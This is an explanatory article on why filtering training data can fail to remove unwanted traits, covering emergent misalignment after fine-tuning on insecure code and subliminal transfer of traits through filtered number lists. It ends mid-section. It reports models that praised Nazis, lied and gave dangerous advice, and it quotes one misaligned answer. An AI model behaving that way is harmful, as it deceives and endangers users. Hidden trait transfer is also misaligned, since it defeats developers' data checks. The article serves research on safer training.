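# Data Cleaning and Entangled Representations: Why Removing Bad Training Examples May Not Remove What a Model Learned From Them

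## What a training example does to a model

Data cleaning means removing or repairing bad examples before a model learns from them. Developers of large language models use it for both safety and quality. If a model flatters its users or writes vulnerable code, the obvious remedy is to delete the training examples that show the behaviour and train again. This assumes that the model learned the behaviour from the examples that visibly show it. Experiments have found cases where the assumption fails and others where it holds. The difference depends on where the unwanted signal is, meaning whatever in the training data pushes a model toward a trait its developers do not want. Following a single example through training shows why that signal can be hard to locate.

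### From one example to a changed model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose a training example consists of a request for a Python function that looks up a customer in a database, followed by a response that pastes whatever the customer typed straight into the database query. This is a classic security hole because an attacker can type commands instead of a name. Given the request and the response up to some point, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The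 loss is about 1.6 if that probability was 0.2, and close to zero if it was 0.99.

The program uses the loss to compute the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss on the example most quickly. It then moves every parameter a small step in that direction. In practice, it averages the gradients of many examples before each step. For instance, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained on 5,400 coding examples in batches of 128, so one pass through the data took 43 steps.

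Nothing in this procedure confines the change to the example that caused it, because the same weights process every other input too. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the influence of one example on another into three factors. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, writes the split for a language model roughly as follows:

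Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

The left side is the change in the log-probabilities of the model's possible outputs on some other input x′ after one training step on input x with target y. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. G is the prediction gap, the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the target probabilities, so an example the model already predicts well has only a weak effect. K is similarity, the extent to which the parameters that affect the output on x also affect the output on x′. A is a normalization term, included because probabilities sum to one and raising some must lower others. The approximation holds for small steps. Responses of many tokens complicate it, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies it only to the first token.

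K is the factor that matters most for deletion. It measures how similar two examples are to the network, which may differ from how similar they seem to a human reader. Two texts on unrelated subjects can have a large K, in which case training on one changes the model's behaviour on the other. Deleting an example removes its own effect on the model but leaves the effects of every remaining example that is similar in this sense.

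### The stages of training

Developers apply this loop in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text and learns language, facts and many different voices. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also trains the model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of example responses for it to imitate. Preference training uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ren uses the same analysis of influence for all three kinds of fine-tuning, so the account above applies beyond SFT.

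Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many of the experiments on unwanted traits use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns an addition ΔW, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an addition of rank 32 (the rank Schreiber and Goldstein used) has 262,144 learned numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

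Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat the finished addition as proportional to the sum of the gradients of all N training examples:

ΔW ∝ g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N

Adding up the gradients of individual examples gives a useful but idealized picture of training, since each example's gradient changes as the weights change. A second assumption is that each gradient has two parts. One part improves the model at the task, and the other moves it toward some incidental property of the data, such as a political slant or the manner of a particular kind of person. If every example carries the same incidental property, those parts point the same way and add up, while the parts for a varied task spread over many directions. A property that is faint in any one example can therefore be strong in the total.

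### Representations and directions

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers revise in turn. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B has 94 layers and 4,096 activations per token after each layer, according to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026). A representation is the pattern of activations a model uses to encode a piece of text or a concept.

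The list defines a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe what this "linear representation hypothesis" predicts. Projecting the activations onto the direction should measure roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activations should push the model's behaviour toward the concept. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

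A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a model of the world's text presumably needs far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated, in small artificial networks, that training can pack in more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activations h as a sum of feature directions w, each multiplied by the strength f of its feature. If the directions have length one, reading off feature i by projection gives

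wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

The first term is the wanted value. The sum after it is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ. This works when few features are active at once, because the interference is then small and rare, and a nonlinear step can suppress it. Shi and colleagues give the extreme case of two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

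Overlap also affects training. Suppose an update makes a later part of the network respond more strongly to concept i by adding a small multiple of wᵢ to its input weights. Its response to concept j then also changes, by that multiple times wᵢ · wⱼ. This side effect is small when the two directions are nearly perpendicular and larger when they overlap strongly. Such overlap is one cause of entanglement, in which learning something useful also moves the model toward an unwanted trait because the two share examples, directions or parameters.

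Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Researchers often find single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but mechanisms other than superposition can produce such neurons. Entanglement can occur without superposition, however, because a useful skill and a bad trait can also share training examples.

### Emergent misalignment

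In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published what has become the standard example of how training a model on one task can change its behaviour on others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with responses that contained security vulnerabilities. The users in the dataset had not asked for flawed code, and the responses did not mention the flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

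How often the model misbehaved depended a lot on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report original rates of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions that the same team had preregistered. The lower rate is the better estimate of how widely the trait had spread, though it is still remarkable for a model whose training data contained only code.

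The finding has held up in some models but not in others. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four models on the insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then had GPT-4o grade their answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100 for alignment. GPT-4.1 scored 93 before fine-tuning, 94 after the secure code and 42 after the insecure code. GPT-4o scored 93, 96 and 68. Qwen3-235B fell from 93 to 61 on the insecure code, but it also fell to 82 on the secure code, so part of its decline came from fine-tuning itself. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models and found a consistent effect across random seeds in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also found that the misalignment appeared late. In one run, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had acquired 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment.

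Betley and colleagues included two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure responses unchanged but rewrote the users' messages to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Dubiński and colleagues and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) both report that neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

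The educational control matters a great deal for data cleaning. A filter that scanned the responses for vulnerable code would give the two insecure datasets identical scores, and yet only one of them made the model broadly malicious. The unwanted signal therefore cannot lie in the visibly bad content alone. Betley and colleagues suggested that it lies in what the response implies about its author: a flaw that the user requested needs no malice to explain it, whereas a flaw slipped in silently does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues put this in terms of personas, the characters in whose voice a model can respond:

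P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

The probability that a model gives response y to prompt x is the sum, over personas p, of the probability that p would give y to x, weighted by how likely the model is to adopt p. On this account, training on covert sabotage raises the weight of a malicious persona for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to code, while training on the educational version raises the weight of a teacher persona.

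Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence for a persona of this sort in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large dictionary of directions of which only a few are active at once, to find directions that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. One corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Since the direction could already cause misalignment in the original model, the model apparently did not have to learn malice from scratch. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. Those scores carry too little information to plausibly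 specify a whole malicious character, which again suggests that training drew on a representation already there.

The educational dataset can cause more misalignment than it first appeared to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it again and found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training prompts, mentioning class materials and legitimate purposes, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the reworded questions. The educational framing therefore largely prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but in one of the two models some remained when the questions resembled the training prompts.

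### Two kinds of intervention

A developer who wants to keep a trait out of a model can intervene at two points in the training loop. A data-level intervention deletes, replaces or rewrites all or part of a training example before the model learns from it. An update-level intervention keeps the example but changes what the model learns from it, by altering the gradients, activations, context or reward, or by choosing which parameters to update.

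| Method | Kind | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Data-level | Deletes the examples or passages that a person or a classifier marks as bad |
| Steering during training | Update-level | Adds a direction to the activations, or removes one, while the model trains |
| Gradient projection | Update-level | Subtracts from each gradient the part that lies along an unwanted direction |
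| Gradient routing | Update-level | Sends the updates from marked examples into chosen parameters, which the developer can later remove |

Adding an instruction to a training example edits its text, but the method belongs with the update-level interventions if the response is unchanged and the purpose is to alter what the model learns from that response. The methods also differ in what a developer has to know beforehand. Filtering requires a way to recognize the bad examples. Gradient projection doesn't need them labeled, but someone has to find the unwanted direction in the model or in its updates.

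## Why deleting examples can leave their signal behind

When a developer deletes the bad examples and trains again, an unwanted trait can survive for four reasons:

- the filter missed some of the bad examples;
- the examples that remain each carry a weak trace of the trait;
- learning the useful task moves the model along the trait's direction, however clean the examples are;
- the model already had the trait, and any training of that kind brings it out.

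A trait can be entangled with something useful in two ways. With weak traces, the two share examples, so a developer cannot delete one and keep the other. With useful learning, they share a direction or parameters in the model. Missed examples are filter errors, and traits the model already had do not come from the dataset, so neither is a case of entanglement.

Deleting training examples can reduce a harmful behaviour. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), deleting the preference pairs that a search had linked to a harmful behaviour cut that behaviour by 63% in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. But deletion removes a trait only to the extent that the signal for it was in the deleted examples.

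The calculations below assume that each example pushes the model toward the trait by some number of units and that the pushes add up, as in the gradient sum of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues. They also assume that the share of answers showing the trait rises with the total and then levels off:

trait rate = 1 − exp(−units / 200)

Both assumptions are simplifications, and the figure of 200 is arbitrary.

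### Bad examples that the filter missed

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 examples in a dataset each push a model toward the trait by 1.0 unit, and the rest do not push at all. A model trained on the full dataset shows the trait in 92% of its answers. Filtering out all 500 brings this rate to zero. Filtering out 450 leaves 50 units behind, and the rate is still 22%. Filtering out 495 brings it to about 2%.

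A better detector solves this problem, but it may be hard to build. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives several reasons. Accurate labels are expensive at the scale of pretraining, unwanted content often sits inside harmless documents, and many concepts have both harmful and beneficial uses. Developers therefore must choose between keeping some dangerous content and throwing away useful data. The paper also cites evidence that a small number of malicious documents can influence a model even as models and datasets grow, so a filter that lets through a tiny percentage of a very large dataset may not be good enough.

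### Weak traces in the examples that remain

Now suppose the other 9,500 examples do push toward the trait, by 0.05 units each. A reader would probably not notice so small an effect in any one of them, but together they contribute 475 units, almost as much as the 500 obvious examples. Deleting all 500 obvious examples leaves 475 of 975 units, or 49%, and the trait rate falls only from 99% to 91%.

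| Where the signal is | Units before | Units after deleting 500 examples | Trait rate before | Trait rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in 500 strong examples | 500 | 0 | 92% | 0% |
| 500 strong examples, 9,500 weak ones | 975 | 475 | 99% | 91% |
| Evenly in all 10,000 | 975 | 926 | 99% | 99% |

Improving the detector hardly helps here. If the filter had found only 450 of the strong examples, the trait rate would have been 93% instead of 91%. To lower the rate to 10%, the developer would have to cut the total to about 21 units by keeping only about 420 of the original 10,000 examples.

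When the signal is spread evenly across the dataset, there is no bad subset to find. According to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, every example in the insecure-code data carries the same persona, so the model has no statistical way to separate the persona from the task.

The result in this example depends heavily on the curve levelling off. With 2,000 in place of 200, the same deletion would take the trait rate from 39% to 21%, roughly in proportion to the units removed. Some real data show diminishing returns. Rosser, Lee and colleagues, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Deleting half the mixture at random, which removed about half the bad advice, lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 18.7% to 13.9%. Deleting all the bad advice lowered it to zero, as in the first row of the table.

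Adding up the effects of the remaining examples may also understate how much of a trait survives deletion, because the prediction gap shrinks as the model learns. When strong examples teach the trait early in training, the weak ones have less to add. If the model is trained without the strong examples, each weak one may have a larger effect.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built four datasets to give a model a preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Human annotators and language models then screened out anything that seemed related to the target. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the 8,747 examples of the Reagan set, the share of answers naming Reagan as the model's favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%, although neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o had detected any bias in the data. The effect was weaker for pandas,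 where the preference rose from 13.4% to 30.0%, and for the United Kingdom, where it rose from 5.4% to 11.2%. The preference for New York City fell from 75.8% to 3.4%, but it also fell sharply after training on ordinary data, so the cause was probably something other than the hidden signal.

These datasets consisted entirely of examples made to carry a bias, which favours the effect. The effect is an instance of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. The distinction between a missed example and a weak trace depends partly on the detector, since text that looks clean to GPT-4o might not look clean to a better tool. In practice, a developer who finds missed examples can delete them and keep most of the dataset, whereas deleting weak traces means giving up most of it.

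Deleting smaller pieces can lessen that problem if the trace sits in a few words of each example. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that filtering individual tokens worked much better than filtering whole examples. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence by altering the data for 5% of the prompts. But they found token filtering less reliable than the other methods they tried when the trait was broad and diffuse. A cheerful tone, for example, can run through a whole response, with no particular words to cut.

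Another option is to reverse the bad examples. In the worked example, turning 500 pushes of +1.0 into pushes of −1.0 would bring the total to −25 units, enough to cancel the weak traces that deletion leaves behind. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the pairs it had identified cut the harmful behaviour by 78%, compared with 63% for deleting them. Swapping modestly reduced capabilities when applied at scale, while deletion did not reduce the abilities tested.

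### Useful learning that carries the trait along

A trait can also grow when every training example is clean. Let u be the unit vector in weight space along which the model gets better at the task, and let s be the unit vector along which the trait grows. If the cosine between them, c = u · s, is 0.3, then ten units of progress on the task raise the trait by 10 × 0.3 = 3 units. Deleting half of the clean examples might halve both, leaving five units of progress and 1.5 units of the trait.

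Gradient projection can do better, at a price. Applied to s, it turns u into u − cs. The task progress that remains is

u · (u − cs) = 1 − c²

At a cosine of 0.3, this removes 9% of the progress, which a developer can make up with about 10% more training. At 0.9 it removes 81%, and making the same progress would take more than five times as much training, even if the directions stayed fixed throughout. At 1 it removes all of the progress and more training can't make up the loss, so update-level methods also fail when entanglement is strong.

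This argument depends mostly on how large the cosine is in practice. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, and projecting out one would remove about 0.02% of the other. A cosine of 0.3 or more would therefore need an explanation, such as the model using the trait to do the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect projection to remove little of the task signal when the task is varied. Under their assumptions, the share removed is at most proportional to 1/√r, where r is the number of distinct components in the task. With 100 components, the loss would be on the order of a tenth.

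Bhalla and colleagues rely on a similar separation. They treat the reward in post-training as a sum of scores for different concepts, so a developer can subtract the score for an unwanted concept. They note that this decomposition assumes the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent. That assumption fails when a model picks up a trait while learning something useful.

Projection may also fail if the trait helps the model predict the training data. It blocks one direction, but any other change that produces the trait can still lower the loss. *Intentional design*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives projection as an example of a method that fails when the data imply that the model needs to learn the concept.

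A trade-off between usefulness and safety does not by itself prove that the directions overlap. *Concept Influence* reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on more data improved its instruction-following but worsened its score for "evil" behaviour, which looks like entanglement. But a model trained on only the 5% of examples that the paper's method rated safest matched the capability of one trained on the full dataset, with a substantially lower "evil" score. Much of the apparent conflict came from the choice of examples, so filtering could reduce it.

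Wang, Xu and colleagues state that features behind unintended behaviour are usually weak and entangled with the intended ones. Their measurements support the narrower claim that two models represented the hidden signal before any fine-tuning. The models' hidden states gave more probability to "New York City" on the biased data than on normal data, and the gap grew toward the end of the text. These measurements don't show how much useful learning a developer would lose by removing the signal.

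### A trait that the model already had

Fine-tuning can make a trait more common without teaching it. Suppose a pretrained model answers as an assistant 15% of the time and otherwise rambles or continues the user's text. The assistant character it learned in pretraining shows some trait in 60% of its answers, and the trait never appears otherwise, so the overall trait rate is 9%. If fine-tuning teaches the model to answer as an assistant 95% of the time, the trait rate rises to 57%. Someone comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would suspect the fine-tuning data, even though no example in it showed the trait.

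Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* offers seven hypotheses, three of which trace the surviving trait to pretraining. Data about the model's identity may lead Gemini, the company's model, to adopt a "Gemini" character from its pretraining data. The fine-tuning data may not show how to behave in some situation, so the model falls back on what it learned earlier. Or the trait may be so firmly established that any fine-tuning data would produce an assistant with it. In the second case, deletion does not help because it adds no information about the desired behaviour, so the developer would have to supply examples of it.

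The "toxic persona" direction that already existed in GPT-4o is evidence that such traits can predate fine-tuning. The safety tests in *From Data to Behavior* also fit this idea, though less clearly. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.75% of attack prompts before fine-tuning, 45.40% after training on insecure code, 47.85% after training on secure code, and 44.85% after training on ordinary instruction data with no safety content. So replacing the insecure code with secure code would not have helped here. However, the differences are only a few points, and they could also mean that fine-tuning of any kind weakened the model's earlier safety training.

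### Balanced image datasets

Fairness researchers encountered a version of this problem before it came up in language model training. An early approach to reducing discrimination was to remove a protected attribute, such as race or gender, from the data. This often failed because other variables in the data were still correlated with the attribute. A postcode, for example, can act as a proxy for race.

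Image recognition has the same problem, and the proxies are harder to list. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied models that label objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and activities in another collection, imSitu. They measured "leakage", the accuracy with which a separate classifier could guess a person's gender from the labels alone, where 50% is chance. They then deleted images until men and women appeared about equally often with each label.

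In imSitu, balancing reduced leakage from the dataset's own labels from 68.3% to 54.0%, but leakage from the trained model's predictions fell only from 76.9% to 74.8%. "Bias amplification", how much more a model leaks than expected from its accuracy, changed little, from 20.5 to 21.6 points. In COCO, balancing lowered the model's leakage from 70.5% to 63.2%, but amplification again stayed about the same (9.9 points before, 10.4 after). Balancing also cut the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156 and made the model much less accurate.

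Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models were using features that nobody had labeled. Suppose children often appear in pictures of cooking, and they appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset. A model could associate children with cooking and so predict cooking more often for women, even if the dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking. This resembles the problem of weak traces, because a developer can balance the labels but has no practical way to balance every unlabeled feature.

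Their remedy kept the images and changed the training. They trained a second network to predict gender from the model's activations, and trained the model to do its task while making that prediction harder. This reduced amplification to 6.6 points in imSitu and 4.6 in COCO, but lowered F1, a measure of accuracy, by about two points and one point respectively.

Later work showed that proxies for gender remain even when the people in an image are hidden. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) covered each person in the COCO images with a rectangle and trained a classifier to predict gender from what was left. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image from one group above a random image from the other, was 70.8%, compared with 93.4% for unaltered images and 50% for chance. Even a classifier given only the average colour of each image reached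 58.0%, probably because many pictures labelled male show grassy sports fields.

Meister and colleagues also examined the adversarial method from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* and found that 76.8% of the information it removed came from the scene rather than the person. They concluded that removing every cue is largely infeasible because some may be necessary for recognizing objects. Overlapping directions create a similar problem, since removing one feature can also remove information the model needs for another. They did not claim that each cue causes unfair treatment. Meister and colleagues recommended measuring performance separately for each group and using models designed to account for group differences.

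### Observations that would tell the routes apart

The four explanations lead to different predictions, which developers can check before deciding what to do. The table gives the predictions for each explanation as if it were the only cause.

| Observation | Missed examples | Weak traces | Useful learning | Already in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer uses a better detector | Trait falls toward zero | Trait persists until most of the data are gone | Trait falls only as the skill falls | Little change |
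| The developer compares deleting flagged examples with deleting as many at random | Flagged deletion works better | It works somewhat better, or no better if the traces are even | No difference | No difference |
| A different teacher, without the trait, writes all the responses | Trait disappears | Trait disappears | Trait remains if the skill does | Trait remains |
| The model trains only on a clean-looking, unrelated slice, such as coding | No trait | Trait grows with the traces in that slice | Trait appears only if the slice teaches the relevant skill | Trait appears |
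| The developer writes the first words of an answer for the model before fine-tuning | No trait | No trait | No trait | Trait appears |

Deleting the same number of examples at random is an essential control, because a smaller dataset can weaken a trait simply by giving the model less training. The comparison is easy to misread when the trait rate has levelled off. In the example with 9,500 weak traces, deleting the flagged examples removes 51% of the signal and deleting 500 at random removes 5%, but the trait rates are 91% and 99%. A developer could miss that difference with a small set of test questions. Repeating the comparison after less training, when the trait rate is still well below its ceiling, can make the difference easier to see.

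Replacing the responses is often more informative than deleting them. Researchers at Google DeepMind point out that methods for tracing a behaviour to its training examples usually estimate the effect of removing a few of them. If any sufficiently large part of the dataset can produce the trait, removing a few examples will change nothing, and every example will look harmless. Replacement lets the developer change thousands of responses while keeping the prompts and the size of the dataset fixed. If the trait goes away, its source was in the responses. This test does not distinguish missed examples from weak traces, so the developer still needs to vary the detector or replace random fractions of the data.

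Training on an unrelated slice has the opposite weakness. Rosser and colleagues found that training on coding problems alone brought out several behaviours unrelated to code. They suggested that either the coding data carried faint traces of the behaviours or the model already had them as part of an assistant character. Writing the opening words of an answer for the untrained model helps to decide between these explanations, but the result is informative mainly if the behaviour appears. An earlier OLMo checkpoint gave usable assistant answers just 0.6% of the time, with or without the opening words, so the absence of a trait there would be weak evidence that the model hadn't learned it. The test is still sensible to run first because it needs no retraining, which took most of the time and money in Rosser and colleagues' experiments.

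## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through data that never mention them

The datasets in *From Data to Behavior* consisted of ordinary text, so a more careful reader might still have found hints of Reagan or pandas in them. Such hints were much less likely in the main experiment of *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), where the training responses were lists of numbers. The paper studied distillation, a common way of building models in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, often after deleting the bad ones. It tested whether the student could still acquire the teacher's traits from the outputs that remained.

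### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

The teacher and the student start as copies of the same model. The researchers gave the teacher a trait, either by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation). One prompt told the teacher that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and a filter discarded every response that contained anything other than numbers in the required format. The researchers fine-tuned the student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, then asked it to name its favourite animal, wording the question in many ways.

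The student named the owl more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite animal named it 12% of the time, according to a Spanish news report, EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*. This second student is an important control because training on number lists alone might shift a model's answers about animals. The students' preferences rose considerably across ten animals and trees.

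Cloud and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The student became misaligned even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the filter kept only correct answers whose reasoning showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on this reasoning also became misaligned, but students trained on reasoning from aligned teachers did not. One misaligned answer, quoted in the title of Hughes (2026), was *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Code written by a teacher could also pass on a trait.

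The evidence suggests that the filters did not simply miss readable references to the trait. The researchers searched the filtered data with language-model classifiers, showed the examples to a model in its prompt, and read many of them by hand, but none of these methods reliably revealed the trait. A failed search is weak evidence that there was nothing to find, but changing the student model gave stronger evidence. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed on the preference for owls to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained readable references to owls, the Qwen student should have been able to pick up the preference too. Transfer also failed between most pairs of OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, and Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint.

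Subliminal learning looks like an extreme case of weak traces, since every list comes from the same biased teacher. But a teacher built on an unrelated model can write equally useful lists without the signal.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student shares its teacher's starting weights, one small enough step of gradient descent toward the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the inputs were. The argument is short to first order, which means ignoring effects that become negligible for small changes.

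Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and τ the small change that turned them into the teacher's weights. For an input x, let J be the matrix that records how much each output of the model changes per unit of change in each weight. The teacher's outputs are then approximately

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Jτ

The student starts at θ₀ and learns to match these outputs. If its loss is half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's, the gradient at θ₀ is −JᵀJτ. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights by

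σ = η JᵀJτ

To see whether this step points toward or away from the teacher's change, take the dot product of the two:

σ · τ = η ‖Jτ‖² ≥ 0

The right side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change had no first-order effect on the outputs the student copied. This holds even if x has no connection with the trait. If the teacher's change τ was one small gradient step that reduced some loss, such as the loss on a set of texts praising owls, to first order the student's step can't raise that loss.

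With the usual language-model loss, the result includes an extra factor for the spread of the predicted probabilities, but it still can't be negative. Students in these experiments train on sampled tokens instead of the teacher's full probabilities, so for them the result is guaranteed not to be negative only on average over many samples.

The experiments go beyond the theorem's assumptions. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so τ is zero and the theorem does not apply, unless some small weight change would have had nearly the same effect as the prompt. Filtering changes which outputs the student copies. The proof also requires the student to take a plain gradient step. Adam, the optimizer most developers use, rescales the step for each weight separately, and LoRA confines the step to a few directions. Either change can break the proof.

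The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer. Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's change is (3, 1). Only the first weight affects the numbers, with J = (0.2, 0), so the student's step is η(0.12, 0). Its dot product with the teacher's change is 0.36η, which is positive, as the theorem requires. Now suppose the model's score for "owl" falls by 1 for each unit of the first weight and rises by 5 for each unit of the second. The teacher's change raises the score by 2, while the student's step lowers it by 0.12η. This couldn't happen if the teacher had made its change by one gradient step on the owl score, but it can happen after many steps or with a trait that arose as a side effect. The theorem therefore helps explain transfer but doesn't predict how strong it will be.

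If the student starts from different weights, its matrix J differs from the teacher's, and the squared length in the formula is replaced by a term that can be positive or negative. Training also pushes the student to close every other gap between the two models, and the trait may account for a tiny part of the total difference.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A student learned to recognize digits even though its training data included no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

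### Which numbers carry the trait

*It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, proposed that the model internally links certain numbers to certain animals. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activations by a vector for that token. These vectors overlap, as concept directions do in superposition, so pushing the activations toward "owl" can also raise the score of "087".

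On this account, the owl prompt makes the teacher slightly more likely to write 087. The student learns to write 087 more often, which also raises its score for "owl". Zur and colleagues call such pairs entangled tokens, a narrower use of the word than entanglement between a skill and a trait. They tested the idea without training by telling Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved a number. When the number was 23, the probability that the model named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. This method worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas fine-tuning on a teacher's numbers had worked for 7. The two methods tended to succeed and fail on the same animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually common in the lists written by the teacher prompted to love that animal.

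If rare numbers carry the signal, a teacher that never writes them should pass on less of the trait. When Zur and colleagues restricted a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to tokens with a probability above 5%, the share of student answers showing the preference for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Some of the trait still transferred, so either some entangled numbers are fairly common or something else carries part of the signal.

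Schrodi and colleagues trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the target animal, and the preference still transferred, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Schrodi and colleagues instead pointed to "divergence tokens", the places in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would have continued the list differently. After the same numbers, for example, an owl-loving teacher might write 4 where a cat-loving one would write 6. These places are rare, but when Schrodi and colleagues left them out of the student's loss, the effect disappeared, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

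This result favours filtering single tokens over whole examples, but a developer would have to find the right tokens. A researcher who planted the preference can easily compare teachers with different favourite animals. A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for has no obvious second teacher for the comparison.

The two accounts differ on whether the order of the numbers matters. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's numbers across all its responses, keeping the same numbers but destroying their order, transfer fell sharply. Schrodi and colleagues got the same result in Qwen and in Google's Gemma. This counts against any explanation based only on how often each number appears. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that frequencies alone can produce much of the transfer in some models. They drew numbers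 independently at random, matching only the frequencies with which the teacher chose its first number. These artificial lists kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in three versions of Pythia-160M, a small research model, and between 5% and 36% in four versions of OLMo-1B. The relative importance of single numbers and their order apparently varies from model to model.

In a preliminary experiment without a teacher, described in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers and changed the models' favourite animals by choosing which numbers to leave out of the loss. The links between numbers and animals must therefore already exist in a model before any biased teacher uses them. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed, so a general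 blacklist of suspicious numbers would not work.

### A preference as a single direction

Blank and colleagues looked for the trait in the model's activations instead of in the numbers. They measured two average differences on the same number prompts:

v(teacher) = activations with the trait prompt − activations with a neutral prompt

v(student) = activations after fine-tuning − activations before fine-tuning

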